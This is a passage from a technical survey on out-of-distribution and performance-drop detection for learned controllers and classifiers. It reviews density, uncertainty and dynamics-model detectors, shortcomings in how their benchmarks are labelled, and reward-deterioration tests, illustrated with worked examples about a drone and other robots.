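The size of a shift does limit the harm it can do. The total variation distance between $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set $A$ of environments:

$$\text{TV}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}') = \sup_A\ \left|\mathcal{D}'(A) - \mathcal{D}(A)\right|$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no environments in common. If costs always lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality applies:

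$$\left|C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi) - C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)\right| \le \text{TV}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}')$$

The proof uses the fact that the expected cost equals the probability that the cost exceeds $t$, averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1. For each $t$, the environments with a cost above $t$ form a set whose probability changes by at most the total variation distance. The expected cost is the average of these probabilities, so it also changes by at most that distance.

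A small shift can therefore change task performance only slightly. Suppose a policy crashes in 10 percent of training environments, and 5 percent of the environments at a new site come from an unknown source while the rest come from the training distribution. Even if the policy crashes in all the unfamiliar environments, its crash rate at the new site is 14.5 percent.

A large shift does not necessarily change the expected cost. For example, if every training building had white walls and every new building has blue ones, the two distributions have no environments in common, so the distance is 1 and the inequality allows any change in expected cost. But if the policy steers by depth images and the paint does not affect the depth sensor, the drone flies exactly as before and the expected cost does not change.

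The guarantee for small shifts is also of limited use, because total variation distance can be large even when two environments look almost the same. If every wall in the new buildings is one shade darker than any wall in training, the distance is 1, the same as if the drone had moved to a forest. Real deployments will often have a distance close to 1 for trivial reasons like this.

The distance in the inequality is also between environments, not images. If wind blows in every deployment environment and in no training environment, this distance is 1, but the drone's first depth image may have the same distribution in training and deployment. So even with a perfect detector of changes in those images, the absence of an alarm guarantees nothing about cost.

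### Where harmless shifts come from

A policy's output may not depend on the feature that changed. Its sensor may not record the feature, as a depth camera does not record the colour of paint, or designers may have trained the network to give the same output despite the change. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the architecture of image networks and the use of altered training images both help keep the output the same under shifts such as noise or a change of position. A detector that works on raw images may still flag these changes. Atypicality scores can also rise when the output stays the same. In SCOD's worked example, the score rises about 200-fold for an input that leaves the output unchanged if the second weight is zero.

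Feedback can also correct errors before they affect the task. Suppose a steady wind pushes a drone 10 cm off course between one command and the next, and each command removes 80 percent of the offset. The offset never grows beyond 12.5 cm. If the drone instead followed a fixed list of commands at twelve per second, it would drift 120 cm every second.

Many tasks also tolerate some error. A gripper that opens to 10 cm can be 2 cm off-centre and still close around a mug 6 cm wide. If new lighting adds 1 cm of error to the robot's estimate of the mug's position, the robot may still pick up every mug.

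Finally, the new conditions may be easier. An empty warehouse at night looks very different from a busy one during the day, but it has fewer people and vehicles to avoid, so a robot can navigate it more easily if there is enough light.

### Where unflagged harm comes from

A detector cannot respond to a variable that no sensor records. A depth image does not show the wind in the experiments by Farid and colleagues, nor would it show a heavier payload or a worn propeller. The images may look unusual once the drone has drifted towards a wall, but an alarm at that point may be too late.

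Policies also fail on ordinary inputs, and a shift can make the difficult ones more common. Suppose 5 percent of training fields contain a narrow gap, and the policy crashes in half of these fields but in only 2 percent of the others. Its overall crash rate is 4.4 percent. At a new site, half of the fields contain a narrow gap, and the crash rate rises to 26 percent. The total variation distance is 0.45, so the rise of 21.6 percentage points is well within the bound. Yet every image from the new site resembles some of the training images, and a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores might flag very few of them. A detector that compared whole batches of images could detect the increase in narrow gaps, but it would need many images.

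The objective can change too. If people start working near the drone, the operator may raise the distance threshold in the cost function. The same flights, with the same images, then have a higher cost. Strictly speaking, this is not a distribution shift, and a density-based detector will not raise an alarm, even though the policy may no longer be good enough.

### How many errors a perfect OOD detector finds

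Guérin and colleagues measured how much detecting unusual inputs differs from detecting errors. They used image classifiers, for which the correct answer for each test image is known, and counted an image as out of model scope if the network misclassified it. Whether an image is out of model scope therefore depends on the network, whereas its out-of-distribution (OOD) status depends only on the training data.

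The experiments used three collections of ordinary images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The researchers paired each collection with nine OOD datasets. Three contained images from new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the ordinary images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network fail. They tested two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, on each of the 27 datasets.

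They knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector that rejects all of these images and accepts all others. They then measured how well it found the network's errors, using recall (the share of errors that the detector rejects) and precision (the share of rejected images that are errors). Missed detections lower recall, and false alarms lower precision.

For new classes, median recall was below 0.93, so in most cases the perfect OOD detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors. Its precision was always 1, because a network cannot give the right answer for a class that is not among its possible outputs. For altered and adversarial images, recall was even lower and precision also fell considerably.

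The missed errors are mistakes on ordinary images, so recall is low when a network makes many of them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), which used the same image collections and types of network, reports 73 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 for both networks. In a test with 100 ordinary images and 100 from new classes, such a network would make 27 errors on the ordinary images and 100 on the others. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 errors on new classes, a recall of 0.79.

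The brightness example from the first section shows how precision can fall. The ResNet's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images was 93.7 percent. The table shows what its accuracy at each brightness level implies for a perfect OOD detector tested on equal numbers of original and brightened images.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Precision at finding errors | Recall at finding errors |
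|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 0.62 | 0.91 |

At a factor of 2, about four out of five rejections would be unnecessary, and the detector would still miss a quarter of the errors. Both proportions fall as the shift becomes more damaging, because brightened images then account for more of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, pair by pair, across the 54 combinations of dataset and network. One used Mahalanobis distance, and another, Outside-the-Box, drew boxes around the features of the training images and rejected anything outside them. The other four used the classifier's outputs: the maximum softmax probability, an energy score computed from the logits, and a version of each that first clips unusually large activations. The rankings depended on whether the detectors were judged on finding OOD images or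 errors. Outside-the-Box, for example, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images.

The distinction also affects how designers should fit a monitor. The ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats these 127 as examples of safe inputs. When the researchers fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box to only correctly classified images, its mean recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Its mean precision stayed at 0.68, although a statistical test across the datasets found a slight loss.

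These results are for image classifiers, and the numbers do not apply to controllers. A classifier's answer is right or wrong for each image, but a controller can recover from a poor command or crash after a series of commands that each looked reasonable. Precision for new classes would also no longer be perfect, because a drone that has never encountered a statue may still fly around it safely.

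### Foreign images with high likelihood

A density model can also fail to detect the shift itself. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of house numbers from SVHN. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a more likely image.

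| Training data | Score on new images of the same kind | Foreign data | Score on foreign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

In both cases, the model assigned a higher likelihood to the foreign images than to images of the kind it was trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore be less likely to flag house numbers than ordinary images.

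The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause this result. It also appeared with two other kinds of generative model, the variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. The effect was not symmetric, because Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

For a simplified type of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the difference by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. The sensor from the normalizing-flow example shows how variance can have this effect. Its training readings have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose new readings from a different source have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5. Under the training density, the average log density is about −2.11 for the training readings and −1.64 for the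 new ones, because the new readings stay closer to the mean. Small differences like this add up over thousands of pixel values.

### The typical-set reply

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that the house-number images are like points near the centre of a high-dimensional normal distribution, where the density is high but samples almost never fall. They recalled that an all-black image had the highest density of any image tested under a model of FashionMNIST, although the model never generates one. They therefore proposed flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

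Their test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and compares the average negative log-likelihood with the average over the $N$ training inputs:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(\tilde{x}_m) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n)\right|$$

The detector raises an alarm if $\hat{\epsilon}$ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers computed $\hat{\epsilon}$ for many random batches of $M$ ordinary images held out of training and chose a value that 99 percent of the batches stayed below. The table shows the share of foreign batches that the detector flagged.

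| Model and training data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test flagged between 1 and 5 percent of ordinary batches in these experiments. With batches of ten images, it solved the original problem with house numbers. However, the PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same likelihoods, so no threshold could separate them. The same happened when Glow was trained on photographs of faces and tested on images from CIFAR-10.

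A drone's camera taking twelve images per second would supply ten in less than a second. The test assumes that the images in a batch are independent, but successive camera images are not, so a threshold based on that assumption could produce many more false alarms in flight.

### The choice of representation

Better density models would not remove every problem. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) assume that the designer knows the true density and show that anomaly detection results still depend on how the data are represented. This is because of the change-of-variables formula, which normalizing flows also use. When an invertible function converts the inputs into another form, their density falls where the function spreads them apart and rises where it brings them together.

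Suppose the distance $d$ from a robot to the nearest wall is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 10 metres. Its density is 1/9 throughout that range, so no distance is more unusual than any other. Some depth sensors record the inverse distance, $1/d$, which contains the same information. The density of $1/d$ is $d^2/9$, or about 0.11 for a wall at 1 metre and 11.1 for a wall at 10 metres. A detector that flags low density would treat nearby walls as unusual. If the sensor recorded $d^2$ instead, the density would be $1/(18d)$, and the detector would treat distant walls as unusual.

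Le Lan and Dinh prove that the problem is general. For a wide class of distributions, there is a representation in which every input has the same density, and there are others in which ranking the inputs by density gives almost any order. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of representation can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution the same. The typicality test has the same problem. If every input has a density of 1, the average log-likelihood always equals its expected value, so the test never raises an alarm.

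Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of representation should not affect whether a detector flags an input. They accept that prior knowledge can justify choosing one representation over another, but they object to methods that use whatever form the data happen to come in.

One remedy is to divide the training density by a second density that describes the expected anomalies. A change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this likelihood ratio is a principled method and not just a repair. Bayes' rule supports them, since the odds that an input is OOD depend on a ratio:

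$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

Here ID means the input comes from the training distribution. The ratio is difficult to use because the designer has to guess $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ before any OOD data arrive. Even a perfect ratio indicates only whether the inputs have shifted. If the walls change from white to blue, it correctly gives overwhelming odds that the images are OOD, whether or not the drone flies any worse.

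### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

Guérin and colleagues criticise OOD detection as a goal, and Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods do not achieve it. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and confidence-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

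In one test, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the two overlapped in feature space. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A larger test used ordinary ImageNet images to which several labels apply. Confidence scores were low for these images and separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

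They also give an example where a worse density model is a better detector. Ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of ordinary data is the same at 2 and −2, although OOD data are far more likely to be near 2. Using this density as a detector gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with its mean far below zero fits the ordinary data very poorly, but its density falls steadily as the input rises, so higher inputs rank as more unusual and the AUROC is about 0.92.

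Larger networks helped but did not close the gap. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ordinary features and on OOD features, the latter of which a real detector would not have. On a difficult ImageNet test, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, a predecessor of DINOv3. They call the shortfall irreducible for any method based on those features, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

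They object to epistemic uncertainty because, with unlimited training data, the uncertainty about a network's weights would disappear while OOD inputs would still exist. This is true only if the data eventually determine every weight. In SCOD's worked example, adding any number of copies of the same two inputs would leave the second weight just as uncertain, so the score would still respond to inputs that depend on that weight.

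A later paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), describes its results as complementary to those of Li and colleagues but attributes part of the problem to flawed tests. One widely used benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposedly OOD images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.911. The low original score therefore reflected a badly built test more than a limit on detection.

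Results with newer features are also more encouraging. Barkley and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, which are hard to tell apart because both contain small photographs of everyday things. ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 with features from the largest DINOv3 network they tested, so detecting this kind of shift is evidently possible.

### The case for density-based alarms

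An alarm about blue walls correctly signals that the environment has changed, even though it is a false alarm for an operator who wants to detect harm. Knowing about the change can be useful because results from the training environments limit how poorly the policy can be expected to perform at a new site only if the shift is small. After a large shift, the policy may perform just as well as before, but the operator no longer has that assurance and may want to run new tests.

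Evidence from classifiers also suggests that errors are more common on unusual inputs. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found more errors where the features had low probability. They used this to detect mistakes on ordinary test images as well as adversarial and out-of-distribution ones. An unusual input can therefore be a reason for caution, even though it does not prove harm.

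A density-based detector needs only the images that the policy already receives, so it can run without a cost signal. Computing the cost of a flight requires knowing how close the drone came to any obstacle, and a forest has no motion-capture system to measure this distance.

A density-based detector can also raise an alarm before any damage occurs. It might flag a fogged lens from a single image before take-off, whereas the hypothesis test in the earlier example needed four crashes in ten flights to reject the null hypothesis. Depending on how serious a crash would be, the early warning may be worth many false alarms. The designer would still have to test the detector on fogged images, because an image with almost no detail, such as the all-black one, can receive a very high likelihood.

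## Reinforcement-learning detectors that do not use reward

Many detectors built for reinforcement learning monitor the states that the agent visits, the transitions between those states, or the uncertainty of one of the agent's networks, rather than the reward used to train the policy. These detectors are not decision-relevant, even though researchers designed them for control.

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) made the rewards drift and kept everything else in the rollouts the same. The scores of the detectors that monitor transitions did not change. A control detector that also used the rewards had an AUROC of 0.51 for the weakest drift and 0.96 for the strongest.

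### Uncertainty about the value of an action

UBOOD, an early detector by Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, comes closest to using reward. It works with agents that learn an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight:

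$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

In one of their test environments, an agent walks through a grid to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move that reaches the goal, which gives 100. The best undiscounted return from ten moves away is therefore 91. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

UBOOD's score is the epistemic uncertainty of this estimate, $U_Q(s,a)$. In the version that worked best, the value network has ten output layers, or heads, on top of shared hidden layers. Each head gives its own estimate of the value, and the variance of the ten estimates is the uncertainty. The heads should give similar estimates where training data were plentiful and different ones elsewhere. Sedlmeier and colleagues base this on an earlier result that epistemic uncertainty is approximately inversely proportional to the density of the training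 data:

$$\sigma_{\text{epis}}(x) \propto \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

The detector raises an alarm when the uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above its mean over the training data. This threshold is low, because about 16 percent of ordinary samples would exceed it if the training uncertainties were normally distributed.

The inverse relation between uncertainty and density is only approximate. In SCOD's worked example, the input $(0,0)$ never occurred in training but had zero uncertainty. If the relation were exact, a threshold on uncertainty would also be a threshold on density, and UBOOD would make the same mistakes as a density-based detector.

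Using the value network ties the score to the task in one respect, because the score measures disagreement about return rather than pixels. If no head's estimate depends on the colour of the walls, a new colour leaves the score unchanged. But disagreement about return may not affect the agent's decision. Suppose one head estimates values of 90 for going right and 80 for going left, and another estimates 50 and 40. The variance is large, but both heads' estimates favour going right.

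The heads can also give similar estimates that are all wrong. All were trained in the same environment, so in a familiar position they may all estimate a return of 91 even when a new crosswind is about to push the agent into a wall. UBOOD also discards the mean of the estimates, which is the network's prediction of performance.

Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the start and goal positions in the grid, and they moved the landing pad in LunarLander, a simulated rocket-landing task. They counted every sample from a changed configuration as OOD and measured detection with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With ensembles of heads, F1 in the grid ranged from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958, and the best result in LunarLander was 0.903. A version that estimates uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, scored between 0.020 and 0.738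 in the grid and no more than 0.484 in LunarLander.

The lowest ensemble score reflects the labels more than the detector. For the smallest change, the researchers moved the range of start columns one step to the right and the range of goal columns one step to the left. Four of the five start columns and four of the five goal columns still overlapped with training, so about 64 percent of the episodes labeled OOD had a start and goal that could have occurred in training. If the two classes were equally large, a detector that flagged every sample would have scored an F1 of 0.667, almost the same as UBOOD's 0.674.

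Sedlmeier and colleagues also reported the agent's return, which fell as the changes grew, while the ensembles' uncertainty rose. However, the larger changes were also more harmful, so a detector of change and a detector of harm would have produced much the same results in this test. The dropout version's uncertainty fell sharply between two successive configurations even though the return also fell. Dropout had already been unreliable in Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where agents trained to cross the grid from left to right had to cross it from right to left.

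### Prediction error in a model of the dynamics

A second family of detectors learns the environment's dynamics. The detector trains a model on ordinary transitions to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of a shift.

The best-known example is the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM) by Haider, Roscher and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It trains several networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the next state. As Mittag and colleagues describe it, the detector draws candidate next states $\hat{s}^{(k)}$ from these distributions and uses the smallest error as its score:

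$$\text{score}_t = \min_k\ \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(k)} \rVert$$

Taking the minimum avoids false alarms when an ordinary action has several possible outcomes, because only one candidate has to be close to the outcome that occurred.

Checking a dynamics model's predictions can reveal a change in mass that a score for single observations would miss. Suppose a motor pushes a stationary 1 kg cart with a force of 10 newtons for 0.02 seconds. The cart reaches 0.2 metres per second. If its mass is 2 kg, it reaches only 0.1. The cart often moved at both speeds in training, so neither is unusual by itself. But the model uses the action to predict a speed of 0.2. If its usual error is about 0.01 metres per second, the error with the heavier cart is ten times as large.

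Mittag and colleagues compared a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of single states with a simple one-step prediction model. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing upwards, they multiplied every change of state by a constant factor from a third of the way through each episode. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, whereas the prediction model reached 0.868. In LunarLander, they replaced the recorded states with states from a few steps earlier, each of which was ordinary on its own. The AUROCs were 0.504 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.688 for the prediction model.

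Prediction error still does not measure harm. A policy that corrects its errors may balance the pole as well as before on a heavier cart, but the detector will raise an alarm on every push. In the earlier example of a site with more narrow gaps, the drone's physics are the same as in training, so its transitions remain predictable even though it crashes more often. A large error may also mean only that a transition was inherently hard to predict, such as when a robot's foot touches the ground.

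### OOD as a change in transition probability

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) call a transition OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. This definition covers changes in the environment's dynamics, but they also want to detect states that the agent rarely visited or whose outcomes are inherently random. Their practical criterion therefore compares the next state with the one expected from training. A drone trained in gusty weather could trigger an alarm under this criterion whenever a gust hits it, even if the weather is the same as in training.

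They contrast this with uncertainty about value. They count a likely transition as ordinary even when its value estimate is uncertain, and an unlikely transition as OOD even when its value estimate is certain. Under this definition, their "ground truth" always agrees with the transition detector, so the agreement is not evidence that transition probability predicts harm.

COTD trains five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one. It then runs the policy in the training environment and sets the threshold at the $\delta$-quantile of the reconstruction errors. COTD raises an alarm only if the errors of all five networks reach the threshold.

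Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 calibration errors, the threshold is the 50th smallest error, and about 95 percent of *ordinary* transitions exceed it. A single network will detect at least 95 percent of OOD transitions only if their errors are generally at least as large as those of ordinary transitions. The calibration data cannot establish this because they contain no altered environments.

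The detection guarantee comes with a very high rate of false alarms. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use five networks to reduce it. If the networks' errors were independent, about 77 percent of ordinary transitions would still raise an alarm, and the guaranteed detection rate would also fall to 77 percent. The guarantee does not cover performance, because the calibration uses no rewards.

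In each of four simulated environments, the researchers ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 episodes with random disturbances to the actions, and 500 episodes with altered physics, such as different gravity or mass. They also tested whether the detectors could distinguish rarely visited, unpredictable states from frequent, predictable ones. The table shows the AUROC.

| Environment | Rare states: COTD | Rare states: UBOOD | Altered physics: COTD | Altered physics: PEDM | Altered physics: UBOOD |
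|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.583 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.669 |

Uncertainty about value (UBOOD) was nearly as good as COTD at identifying rare states, and better on Pendulum. It was much worse at detecting altered physics in Ant, where it did worse than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UBOOD, because Prashant and colleagues used the dropout version, which Sedlmeier and colleagues had found unreliable. The labels were also crude, because the altered torque in Ant could be anything from half to one and a half times the original, so some episodes labelled "OOD" may have differed very little from training.

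### Three benchmarks

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offered an early common test. They built 90 altered versions of CartPole by giving each of five physical parameters 18 new values. They altered a pendulum task similarly and added noise or blur to the images of the video game Pong. They then tested three uncertainty-based detectors on the versions in which the trained policy failed.

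This selection brings performance into the benchmark, but it also removes the harmless shifts, so a detector is not penalized for raising an alarm at every change in gravity, however slight its effect. The main results also give the best of several trials. For CartPole with a gravity of 78.4, DropConnect, which randomly removes connections in the network, had AUROCs from 0.693 to 0.992 over five trials, with an average of 0.824. For a pole four times the usual length, an ensemble had a best AUROC of 0.993 and an average of 0.883.

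Nasvytis and colleagues objected that such benchmarks use disturbances that are independent from one moment to the next or that stay constant. Dust on a lens causes errors that persist. They therefore added noise in which each value depends on an earlier one:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ determines how much of the previous value carries over. A variant carries over the value from two steps earlier. The policy trains with uncorrelated noise. At a random moment in the test episode, the noise becomes correlated, and all later transitions count as anomalous.

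A one-step prediction model is unlikely to detect this, and PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics for each state variable over the last ten states, such as peaks and autocorrelations. It passes them to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as unusual. In CartPole with strong noise and one-step correlation, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.93 and PEDM's was 0.60.

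PEDM often did better than DEXTER when the physics changed severely. When the researchers made a severe change to the masses in CartPole, PEDM reached 0.90 and DEXTER 0.66. With a rule that adds up excess scores over time, PEDM took 2.9 steps on average to raise an alarm and DEXTER took 50.9. For a minor change in mass, DEXTER reached 0.75 and PEDM 0.60.

"Light", "medium" and "strong" noise reduce the reward by about 1, 25 and 50 percent. These figures compare policies trained with uncorrelated noise to a policy trained without noise. They do not measure the effect of the noise becoming correlated, which is the change the detectors have to find. One of the new environments has no reward, so a shift there cannot reduce it, but DEXTER still detected one-step correlation in that environment with an AUROC of 0.89.

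#### Comparing forward and backward predictions

Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten independently trained policies in each. They wanted to know whether a detector could separate transitions that are abnormal from those that are merely hard to predict. Their detector, ACTI, learns a forward model $q_f$, which predicts the next state, and a reverse model $q_r$, which works back from the next state to the previous one. It compares the two log-likelihoods:

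$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the two terms should largely cancel. ACTI then measures how far $i_t$ is from its usual value at that point in an episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, followed by two of its variants (0.957 and 0.949). The best detector of another kind was PEDM, with 0.917, and DEXTER reached 0.905. But a control version of ACTI with the same calibration and averaging but no reverse model did just as well. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The control also raised its alarms about two steps earlier and had a significantly better precision-recall score. Comparing forward and backward predictions therefore brought no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend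 the simpler version. Averaging over time helped most. At the middle level of severity, it raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but added four steps of delay.

Their most useful contribution may be a correction to detector testing. Many scores rise during an episode even if nothing goes wrong, so a detector can appear to succeed simply because the anomaly comes late. When the researchers assigned a fake anomaly onset to clean episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, gave significantly different scores before and after it. In the earlier OOD-RL-Bench study, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 after correction for this drift. The remedy is to compare each disturbed rollout with a clean rollout that has the same random seed, at the same time step.

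### What the labels leave out

None of these benchmarks labels individual rollouts by whether the return fell.

| Study | What counts as OOD | Return under the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020) | Every sample from a changed configuration | Reported, and lower for larger changes |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Altered environments in which the policy failed | Used to select environments, but not given in the main results |
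| Nasvytis and colleagues | Every transition after the change begins | Not given in the main results |
| Prashant and colleagues | Episodes with altered dynamics, and rare, unpredictable states | Not given in the main results |
| Mittag and colleagues | Every step after the anomaly begins | Not given in the main results |

The last study's main results use four anomalies that worked in all six environments, but three of them could not have changed the return. For these three (added noise, missing sensor values and a sudden shift in the readings), the researchers ran the policy normally and edited the recorded observations afterwards, so the actions and rewards were the same as in a clean run. Only the fourth anomaly, a stuck actuator, affected the agent's behaviour. The researchers also set the severity of each anomaly by how much it altered the data, not by how much return the agent lost.

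A high AUROC in these studies therefore means that a detector is good at detecting change. The share of its alarms that would signal harm depends on how often changes are harmful, which the benchmarks do not measure. Suppose that conditions change in 100 of 1,000 drone flights, and that the change is harmful in 20 of them. A detector that flags 90 percent of changed flights, harmful or not, and 5 percent of unchanged ones raises 135 alarms. Only 18 of them, or 13 percent, involve a harmful change. If all 100 changes were harmful, the figure would be 67 percent, but the AUROC would be the same.

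The twin rollouts of Mittag and colleagues would also make it easy to measure harm. For a stuck actuator, researchers could subtract the disturbed rollout's return from its twin's and average the difference over many pairs. For the three anomalies that exist only in the recordings, the policy would first have to receive the altered observations while it is running. Researchers could then score the same detectors twice, once on detecting the change and once on detecting the loss of reward. A test by Greenberg and Mannor monitors that loss directly.

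## Testing the reward sequence for deterioration

An operator could monitor a deployed policy by adding up the rewards in each episode and comparing recent totals with earlier ones. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show that this discards much of the information in the rewards. A total is available only after the episode ends, and it weights steps with very noisy rewards as heavily as steps with steady ones.

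Greenberg and Mannor assume a fixed policy whose rewards the operator has recorded over many reference episodes. Offline, their test checks whether rewards in a new environment are lower than in the reference episodes. Online, the policy runs continuously, and the test should raise an alarm as soon as possible after rewards begin to fall, at an unknown time. Training may take millions of episodes, but they want alarms within tens of episodes, or within a single episode if the failure is critical.

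They assume that episodes are independent and come from the same distribution, but they do not assume this of the steps within an episode. They recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained policy in HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-dimensional cheetah has to run as fast as possible. The variance of the reward kept changing during the episode, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. Most standard tests for a falling average do not suit such data because they assume independent samples from one distribution.

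### The uniform degradation test

Let $X$ be the vector of observed rewards, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be its mean and covariance matrix under the reference conditions. The covariance matrix for one episode of $T$ steps, $\Sigma_0$, is estimated from the reference data. Because episodes are independent, $\Sigma$ has copies of $\Sigma_0$ along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If the latest episode is incomplete, the last copy keeps only the rows and columns for the steps observed so far, so the test also works in the middle of an episode.

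The null hypothesis is that the mean is still $\mu$. The alternative is that the expected reward has dropped by the same amount $\varepsilon$ at every step, while the covariance has stayed the same. The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the alternative is true. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the most powerful test for a given false alarm rate compares the likelihood of the data under the two hypotheses. If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

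$$\log\frac{p(X \mid H_0)}{p(X \mid H_A)} = \varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

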